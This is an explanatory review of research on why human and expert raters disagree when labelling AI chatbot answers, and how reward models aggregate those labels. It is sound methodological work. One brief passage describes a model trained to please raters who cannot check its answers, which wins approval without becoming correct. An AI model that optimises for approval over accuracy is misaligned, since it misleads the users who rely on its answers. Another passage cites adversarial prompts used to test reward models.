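*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* tested whether psychiatrists agree about how safe and helpful chatbots are. Four language models replied to 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight scales from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best score. They used a detailed rubric and had spent 90 minutes practising with it together.

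The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The table shows this correlation for each scale, along with each psychiatrist's average score.

| Scale | Reliability | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
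|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
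| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The researchers report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Seven of the ten most disputed replies, including the top six, concerned one or the other. On average, though, the psychiatrists disagreed very slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Their scores on those replies were an average of 0.602 points from their shared mean, compared with 0.598 on suicide, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the lowest figure. When two psychiatrists give the same score and the third is one point away, this measure is 0.44. So the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide, but they generally didn't give the same reply opposite ratings.

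In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never seek help. C emphasised culture and thought a reply might suit one community and be wrong for another. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is principled rather than measurement error, and that more training or discussion would not resolve it.

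### Principle or a poor measure?

The psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. Random slips would not produce such a gap. But the gap alone doesn't establish a difference of principle, because A may simply score more generously.

The best evidence of disagreement on principle comes from the boundaries scale, where A and C held different, recognisable positions on how chatbots should behave. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, explaining that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

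Yet the rubric had partly settled the matter. A 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care when the user needs it. A reply that only suggests seeing a doctor doesn't meet that standard, so if A gave it a 4, A departed from the rubric. C's scores don't fit the rubric perfectly either. A 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. The rubric has no score for replies that lack a disclaimer but don't overstep, and from the interviews, there seem to have been many of these. Some of the lowest agreement in the study may therefore come from a gap in the rubric that the researchers could have filled.

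The harm scores also don't support the researchers' account of C's outlook. They say that C saw the replies as both less helpful and more harmful than the others did, and they take this as a sign of a unified clinical approach. But in the published rubric, a 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 would mean that C thought the replies safer than A and B did. If C instead used the scale upside down, some of the disagreement about harm is a plain mistake.

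Reliability can also be low because the replies are too similar in quality. If the disagreement between raters has a variance of 0.4 and the replies' quality has a variance of 0.1, reliability is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. With the same disagreement but a quality variance of 1.6, reliability is 1.6 / 2.0, or 0.8. The four models were modern, and most of their replies scored near the safe end of the harm scales. The psychiatrists' reliability might have been much higher on a set that included some very bad replies.

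The researchers also point to a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, which they read as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. A constant difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater's scores depend on the replies. C's scores on the boundaries scale were nearly constant.

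The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one reply, without the patient's history, age or circumstances. B said that raters had to imagine the person receiving the reply and might imagine different people. A reply that suits a lonely adult could be dangerous for a teenager in crisis, so two psychiatrists who pictured different users may have answered different questions. The researchers treat this as a limit of the method that no rubric could remove. That is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot, which often has no information about who is writing, but they could have described the user in each case and checked whether the psychiatrists then agreed.

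With only three raters, each approach has one representative, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the person. Each psychiatrist scored each reply once, so the researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement a second reading would have changed. The interviews came after the scoring, so some of the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be afterthoughts. The researchers doubt that discussion would help, but they didn't test this by bringing the psychiatrists back together to discuss the disputed replies, as Cooper and colleagues did with their critiques.

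The study gives good evidence that a careful developer can hire qualified psychiatrists, train them briefly and still get inconsistent labels. It also makes it plausible that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle about disclaimers, but it doesn't show that most of their disagreement was principled. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists of each outlook, have them state their outlook before they begin, and check whether those who share one agree more with each other than with the rest. The researchers recommend asking experts to declare their approach in advance.

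A more concrete rubric would also be worth testing. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians independently rated conversations about suicide on questions such as whether the chatbot had detected a possible risk and clarified it where needed. If psychiatrists rated the same replies with both kinds of rubric, researchers could see how much of the disagreement depends on the rubric.

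The dispute about disclaimers also raises the Euthyphro question. Psychiatrists might help determine whether frequent disclaimers drive suicidal users away, which is a question of fact. But how much of that risk to accept in exchange for greater honesty about what a chatbot is involves values, so even perfect agreement among the three psychiatrists would not have settled it for everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that patients, carers and community health workers may see the matter differently.

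### Experts and crowds on general chat

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks at more ordinary preference data than psychiatrists' ratings of replies about suicide. It uses MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, but raters could call a tie, so in many of these disagreements one expert may have chosen a winner while the other saw no difference.

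Jha compared experts with the crowd on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265. On the MT-Bench test conversations, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

Jha calls 9.2% a minimum, because unanimous items are probably easier. That is a reasonable guess, but the figure depends on how a researcher treats the other items. If a comparison counts as a tie whenever a pair of raters splits, experts and the crowd pick opposite winners in only 2.5% of all comparisons. These must be the same comparisons, about 265 of them, divided by the full 10,461 instead of the 2,885 unanimous ones. With another tie-breaking rule, the figure is 29.8%.

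It is also unclear how much of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers comes from expertise. Two pairs of experts might pick opposite winners nearly as often as a pair of experts and a pair of crowdworkers do, because they are different people. Jha can't check this because MultiPref has only two experts per item. Even where the groups differ, the labels don't show that the experts were right.

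Despite these disagreements, experts and crowd ranked the six models in the same order, because their differences on individual items largely cancelled out. Jha warns against relying on this, and estimates that with ten models, changing the raters would change the rank of at least one model 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so the disagreements could affect it even when the ranking stays the same, though Jha did not train one to test this.

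For studying reasoning, the most useful result would be a split by type of task. Disagreement between experts and crowd mainly about proofs would suggest that the crowd was missing errors, while disagreement mainly about poems would suggest a difference in taste. Jha divides the items only by how far apart the two models were in quality. Disagreement between the groups stayed near 50% whether the models were closely matched or far apart, which is surprising if the experts were simply better at spotting the stronger answer. But a stronger model doesn't always give the better answer, and answers to general chat questions differ in length, tone and layout as well as accuracy. Data of this kind can show that the choice of raters changes the labels, but not whether a disagreement was about reasoning, because nobody recorded which part of an answer decided the rater's choice.

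### Nine experts on business proposals

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* did separate its experts' judgments into parts. Nine experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, giving separate scores for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

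When the researchers edited the model to imitate an expert, it gave exactly the expert's score 36% of the time for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for how specific the proposal was. The rate was 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for whether customers needed the product and 4% for innovativeness. The researchers suggest that the first three were easier because they are visible in the text of the proposal, while the others depend on outside knowledge and values.

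This is the closest these studies come to a split by type of question, but it is a weak guide to where experts disagree. It measures how well one model copied the experts, and a model that ranked every proposal perfectly but always scored a point too high would get 0%. Market size also fits the explanation badly, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers list it among the qualities that often require outside knowledge and personal judgment.

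About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The researchers don't state how many scores they collected, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. No score moved by more than one point, so the experts' opinions may have stayed fairly steady while their sense of the boundary between adjacent scores shifted.

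The experts also explained how they scored, but for seven of the nine, adding their stated criteria to the information used to edit the model made it worse at imitating them. Experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or their explanations may be tidier than their actual reasoning. A small model may also be poor at applying written criteria. Given this result, it isn't safe to assume that an expert's stated reasons are the ones that produced the score.

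Three of the nine experts researched language processing and six worked in information technology. Their training is directly relevant to whether a product would work, but less obviously to how many people would buy it.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers spend years thinking about which features of a case matter, so irrelevant features should not easily sway them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. The bystander can save them in one dilemma by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path. People tend to judge the two acts more alike if they read about the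 pushing first.

The order of the stories shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles that they might cite to justify a verdict, such as the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect.

In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain programme when they read that 200 will be saved, and the gamble when they read that 400 will die, although the outcomes are identical. Philosophers were as susceptible to this as other academics.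 Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who reported familiarity with the problems, a stable earlier opinion or expertise on the very issue were no less susceptible.

Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that the experiments test the wrong skill. They argue that philosophers are experts at constructing and criticising arguments, and don't claim that their first reaction to a story is better than anyone else's. Regina Rini adds, in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015), that philosophers already know the trolley cases. They may be recalling old opinions while other participants are thinking about the cases for the first time, so the two groups may not be doing the same task.

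The reply about arguments is persuasive within limits. A philosopher writing a paper has months to notice an inconsistency and colleagues who can point one out, whereas the 2015 study imposed only a short delay. But this defence doesn't help a philosopher who labels answers quickly and alone, because those conditions are much closer to those of the experiments. The defence also supports asking philosophers, as Cooper and colleagues did, whether an argument works rather than whether an act is wrong.

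Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, so an expert's opinion is a poor reason to accept a claim. This is too sweeping. Statistical training, for instance, seemed to help graduate students avoid the Linda mistake in one version of the problem. The risk of bias is a reason to ask what protects a particular expert from it, such as a proof, a colleague's review or a record of past results.

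### Experts' mistakes in checkable answer keys

Experts make mistakes in answer keys even when the questions have definite answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, written by mathematicians, with final answers that a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error may be in a problem's wording and leave its answer correct, but a person or model whose answer differed from the original key could easily have been right.

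SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each problem comes with tests that the repaired program must pass, and OpenAI paid software developers to screen the problems before it released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, because the audit selected ones that models often failed.

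In both cases, the experts had reviewed the material before release. Mathematics and programming also offer unusually good ways to find mistakes, since a mathematician can work through a disputed proof and a programmer can run the code. An answer key for moral dilemmas or business proposals may contain as many mistakes, but no one can run a program to find them. Statistical tests can sometimes cast doubt on a single key, but they don't replace checking the reasoning.

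These corrections should affect how developers treat a rater who disagrees with the key. If a key is right 98% of the time and a rater 80%, the rater is usually wrong when they differ. But if an audit finds that the key is right only 80% of the time on some type of problem, the key and the rater are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, provided their mistakes are independent.

### When agreement among experts is evidence

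Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a dispute between researchers who are sceptical of expert judgment and others, such as the psychologist Gary Klein, who have documented what experts do well. They think a clear consensus has emerged since the 1990s. They cite a 2009 article by Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had started as a sceptic. Kahneman and Klein agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust when a subject has regular patterns and the experts have had a good chance to learn them. Weather forecasters, for instance, have that chance because they find out the next day whether it rained.

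Of these conditions, expert raters most often lack this kind of feedback. The psychiatrists who scored a chatbot's replies could not learn what happened to the users, because the users in the study were invented and the replies were never sent. Clinical practice gives some feedback, but it may be slow and incomplete. A meta-analysis cited in the study found that clinicians predict suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Developers can supply some feedback by including questions with known answers and showing experts their results. That would improve an expert's judgment on similar questions, but might not on others.

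Experts also need to reach agreement independently, as Goldman's example of the disciples shows. Hiding labels until everyone has finished prevents direct copying, but it doesn't remove the influence of a shared teacher or textbook. If three economists from one department approve an argument, a developer would learn more from a statistician's approval than from that of a fourth economist in that department. When experts share a rubric, their agreement may likewise come from the rubric. Training raters together makes their labels more consistent, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the labels are right.

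The experts' skill must also be relevant to the question. An answer about a risky investment might need an economist to check the forecast, a statistician to check the probabilities, and the investor to say how much a loss would hurt. When one expert gives a single score to the whole answer, people can give too much weight to that expert's judgment of the parts outside their expertise.

These conditions apply when experts are supposed to detect something. If a hospital asks its psychiatrists and patients to decide whether its chatbot should open every conversation with a disclaimer, they don't need a track record, because they are choosing a rule. But like any negotiated rubric, the rule doesn't settle factual questions. A rater with evidence that disclaimers drive suicidal users away may be right about that even if every psychiatrist on the committee disagrees.

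## What errors and real differences do to a reward model

Developers who don't know why their raters disagree can still train on every label and hope the mistakes cancel out. Random mistakes often do, but a mistake that many raters share doesn't, and it can lead the reward model to score a false answer above one that most raters preferred.

### Three answers about a screening test

Suppose 100 raters rank three answers, A, B and C, to a question about the screening test described earlier. Sixty rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If each rater compares every pair, the votes are:

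| Comparison | Votes for the first answer | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 100 | 0 |

A wins a majority against both B and C. But if we add up the share of votes each answer wins, B comes first with 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, followed by A with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and C with 0.4.

A reward model trained on these votes also puts B first. If C's score is 0, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of raters chose A. If the language model starts out producing A and B equally often, the best policy with β at 0.1 produces B about 21 times as often as A. Without C, the same raters' votes would have put A's score 0.41 above B's, and the policy would have produced A about 58 times as often as B. Including C raises B's score relative to A's because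 every rater prefers B to C.

Whether B should win depends on why the 40 raters ranked A last. The table describes two sets of answers that could produce these votes.

| Answer | If raters have different values | If 40 raters share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the correct 9% and advises against the test | Gives the correct 9% |
| B | Gives 9%, explains both sides and leans towards the test | Claims 90%, with a clear explanation |
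| C | Gives 9% and simply recommends the test | Claims 90%, with no explanation |

In the first case, 60 raters worry more about false alarms and 40 care more about early warning. B is a defensible compromise because nobody ranks it last. In the second case, the 40 raters take a positive result to mean a 90% chance of disease, so they rank the correct answer last. The other 60 know this is wrong, but they still prefer B to C because B is better written, and those votes help B win even though it is false. More generally, training a model to please raters who can't check its answers can raise their approval without making the answers more correct.

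### Why the compromise wins

Any reward model trained this way will tend to favour compromises. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. With three answers, this voting rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. The answers in the example again average 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 points per rater.

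The result follows from how developers fit the scores. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. In the example, the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, which adds up to A's total of 1.2 wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their win totals.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any score, and pairs chosen uniformly at random. Real datasets may not meet the last condition. In the example, if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either one with C, A would come first. A developer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore determine which answer scores highest.

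Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain when disagreement does little harm. If each rater's judgment of an answer is its average value to raters plus independent noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every answer, then with enough votes the reward model will rank the answers correctly by average value. Tired raters who occasionally misjudge an answer roughly fit this description, but raters who misunderstand the screening test don't, because they underrate only the answers with the correct figure.

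Real differences cause another problem, because a vote doesn't record how much a rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm, but 80% vote against it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

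The Borda count can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 raters who like A best pretended to rank B last, A would still have 1.2 points, but C would have 1.0 and B 0.8, so A would win. Their false labels would be neither errors nor honest preferences. Raters who see two answers at a time and don't know how others will vote would find this hard, but an organised group might manage it.

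### What divides raters in ordinary data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers sometimes named opposite winners. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair of answers as divided if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

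The researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset on which raters disagreed, and listed ten sources of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6). A pair can have several sources, so the percentages in the table can add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
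|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
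| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' errors. They have good evidence that style matters. When a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one rater may prefer a 356-word answer and another a 53-word one without either being wrong. Some requests are also ambiguous. When one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database, one answer described the server's virtues and the other imitated its command line. Raters who chose differently may have understood the request differently.

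But the table classifies how the answers differ, not why a rater chose one. If the longer answer also contains a false claim, a rater who chose it may have liked the detail or missed the falsehood. The "errors" class is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers errors in the answers, not errors by the raters. In one example, an answer to a number theory question suggested the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but doesn't solve the user's problem. A rater who preferred that answer may not have known this, or may have thought the other answer was even worse. Most of the requests were open-ended, so errors may explain more of the disagreements about structured reasoning tasks.

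Ordinary reward models don't seem to detect disagreement between raters, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's numerical scores. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The researchers then tested whether a small gap in reward could identify the divided pairs. They measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's made little difference.

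Language models that judge in place of raters had a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge the researchers tested named a winner for 74% of the pairs on which people were divided and 73% of those on which they agreed.

### Votes without a settled view

Zhang and colleagues used existing labels, so they couldn't ask raters to repeat a choice. More recent work suggests that some of the votes they attribute to taste may not reflect a stable taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political questions varied almost at random over time.

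They divide labels into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes contain no information about what the rater values, so developers should discard them or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences are judgments that people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and developers should treat them cautiously and improve the questions.
- Measurement artefacts come from faults such as misreading, so developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
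- Genuine preferences are suitable for training.

To tell errors from real differences, developers can repeat a question later, reword it, reorder its answers, or check whether a rater's views on related questions are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data.

Researchers searched PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people score chatbots' replies, and found 44 cases where someone gave the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

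These proportions depend heavily on the definitions of the researchers, who called a case a non-attitude if they saw no reasonable basis for a preference, as with a greeting. But people in PRISM often score several models' opening replies side by side, so the same greeting might get 100 next to bad replies and 10 next to better ones. It is also unclear how common such contradictions are, because the rate of inconsistency in PRISM is 19.9% in one of the paper's tables and 54.9% in another.

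The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

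Raters gave the first request an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, perhaps because the second was framed as a way to increase power output. The two scores are hard to defend together. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The paper also gives a higher inconsistency rate of 35.7%, but about two-thirds of those inconsistencies come from four pairs of requests that the researchers thought deserved different scores.

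Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways. The tests also can't detect mistakes that a rater makes consistently. The labels of the 40 raters who misunderstand the screening test would therefore probably count as genuine preferences, and developers who followed the recommendations would train on them.

### Who is removed by a consistency filter

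Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency by grouping prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

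A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts.

The 18.6% may overstate the effect of the filter. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%, and all 28 would be just under 19%. The 18.6% may therefore combine the two. The researchers also didn't compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half of the raters, which would probably change a few close verdicts too.

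The more serious problem is that a rater's scores can vary for good reasons. Someone who finds a question about how locks work harmless, but a request for help with a burglary harmful, will give very different scores within the theme of crime. A rater who gives every question about crime a 90 will look consistent, so the formula may penalise people who draw careful distinctions.

Filtering out inconsistent raters may also remove people with a more permissive outlook. The more consistent half of raters gave average harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments bias the results towards leniency. But it could mean that lenient people look at each request separately, while stricter people object to a whole theme. In that case, the filter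 would remove a real difference of opinion.

The filter is less likely to remove a demographic minority. Age, sex, race, income, politics and religion explained little of the inconsistency among 97 raters, although the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. But people with an unusual outlook may not belong to the same demographic group.

Asking people to repeat their ratings is a fairer test, because a rater who is lenient both times will pass. But it can still change the balance of opinion if some groups find the questions less familiar. Suppose 30 of 100 raters belong to a minority, and 30% of the minority fail the test compared with 10% of the majority. Removing those who fail leaves 21 minority raters and 63 others, so the minority's share falls from 30% to 25%, although nobody has shown that its members were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether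 this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### What each remedy assumes

Developers can do more than discard labels. The table applies several remedies to the three answers about the screening test. No remedy is best in both cases without some knowledge of why the raters disagree.

| Remedy | Preferred answer if the 40 have different values | Preferred answer if the 40 are mistaken |
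|---|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | B, a compromise | B, which is false |
| Change the 40 raters' labels to match the majority | A, which 40 people ranked last | A, which is correct |
| Train one reward model for each group | A for the 60 and B for the 40 | A for the 60 and B for the 40, who keep their mistake |
| Estimate a range of rewards and avoid divisive answers | B, a compromise | B, which is false |
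| Reject false answers, then pool the votes on the rest | B, a compromise | A, which is correct |

**Correcting labels** assumes that a right answer exists and that whoever makes the corrections knows it. In the largest example among these studies, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of answers and kept 26 million after checking and filtering. People verified a small share, and language models guided by those labels judged many more. In the final stage, which involved no people, the researchers kept a pair without relabelling it if their reward model confidently agreed with its existing label. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake shared by the label and the reward model will survive.

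**One reward per group** assumes that developers can identify the groups and that the groups want different things. It might suit the Malaysian dispute over Bumiputera privileges, where people's views vary with their background. But it would not correct a shared mistake about probability.

**A distribution of rewards** replaces the single score with a range. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much an answer's value varies with whatever the data doesn't record, such as who the rater was. They tested it on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't include which question the rater had answered. On prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above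 the safe one 25.1% of the time. Ranking replies by a pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of each reply's range, reduced the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this by also using ties and the strength of each preference. Their model identified divided pairs better than guessing would, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but still missed much of the disagreement. It predicted raters' choices about as well as an ordinary model.

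Caution about divisive answers makes sense when a reply is helpful but dangerous. But in the screening example, the correct answer is divisive only because 40 raters are wrong. A pessimistic estimate would score it below B, a false answer that nobody ranked last.

A more elaborate model tries to distinguish between kinds of disagreement. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a reward model that is unrelated to the dataset of the same name. It has several scoring heads, each of which gives an answer an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. The idea is that different heads will learn conflicting preferences, while σ will reflect uncertainty. For each head, the formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B is approximately

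P(A preferred to B) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_A² + σ_B²))

If A leads by two points and both standard deviations are zero, the probability is 88%. If both are 2, it falls to 73%. A head with high uncertainty therefore makes weaker predictions and learns less from the pair. A separate component sets each head's weight based on the prompt.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this model scored 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one with a single score. On the harder RM-Bench, it scored 72.9% against 68.6%. Its estimated uncertainty was about 25% higher on unfamiliar data, as the researchers had hoped. But they used existing datasets to simulate disagreement, with labels that follow different criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. They didn't identify groups of people with different values, so the results don't show that the heads can separate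 people's preferences from their mistakes. If raters consistently make the same mistake, a head could learn it as though it were a preference. The component that weights the heads receives only the prompt and any context that developers supply. Without information about the user, it would give both groups in the screening example the same mixture.

**Treating objective and subjective pairs differently** deals with the cause more directly. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a language model tagged each pair for how objective and how controversial the choice was, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Human raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. The guidelines and checks should reduce both misreadings and factual errors.

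Liu and colleagues then trained one Bradley-Terry model on all the pairs, so real differences of preference still end up in a single score. Tagging a whole pair can also be too crude, since one answer may contain both a checkable figure and advice that depends on values. One of their 8-billion-parameter models averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they list, which had 70 billion parameters. Their process changed many things at once, so the averages alone can't show how much of this large improvement came from the tags. The benchmarks' own answer keys may also contain mistakes.

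### Models trained on checkable answers

A model trained on questions with checkable answers may be better at finding a false step, but some evidence suggests that it is worse at predicting where people will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate what share of people would give an item a particular label. The items concerned hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbots' answers.

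The researchers compared DeepSeek's R1 models, which learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, with models built on the same base and trained on human preferences. On items where people were sharply split, the R1 models estimated the split more accurately in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Asking the preference-trained models to reason step by step usually improved their estimates, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be why the R1 models did worse on the sharply split items.

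Neither kind of model did well on the split items. The minority made up between a third and a half of the raters on each one, so a guess of 50% every time would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points. The R1 models' average error was between 22 and 29 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. (In fairness, nobody had told the models that people were divided on all these items.)

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two of the models gave different estimates. The model trained on checkable answers usually focused on the labelling guideline, as if everyone would apply it the same way. The other focused more on differences in people's backgrounds. The first approach suits a task with a clear stated standard, but a judge that uses it everywhere may treat a matter of taste as though it had one right answer. The R1 models date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

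## Deciding whether one rater's divergence is a fault

Developers need to know why raters disagreed before they can choose a remedy for a divided vote. When a single label differs from the experts', five yes-or-no checks can reveal a good deal about the cause. A "no" usually explains the divergence, and a "yes" means the label should go on to the next check.

| Check | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
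| Did the task ask one clear question? | The task is underspecified | Rater and experts probably answered the same question |
| Does the rater give the same label when asked again blind? | The label was a slip or a non-attitude | The label is stable, but may be a stable mistake |
| Does the rater keep the label after reading the experts' reasons? | The rater probably made an error | The rater has a different preference or won't give up an error |
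| Does the rater's own reason hold up? | The rater made an error, which may have caused the label | Nobody has found an error in the rater's reasoning |
| Do independent experts agree, and does their key survive an audit? | The key may be wrong, or experts may differ too | The experts' answer is well supported |

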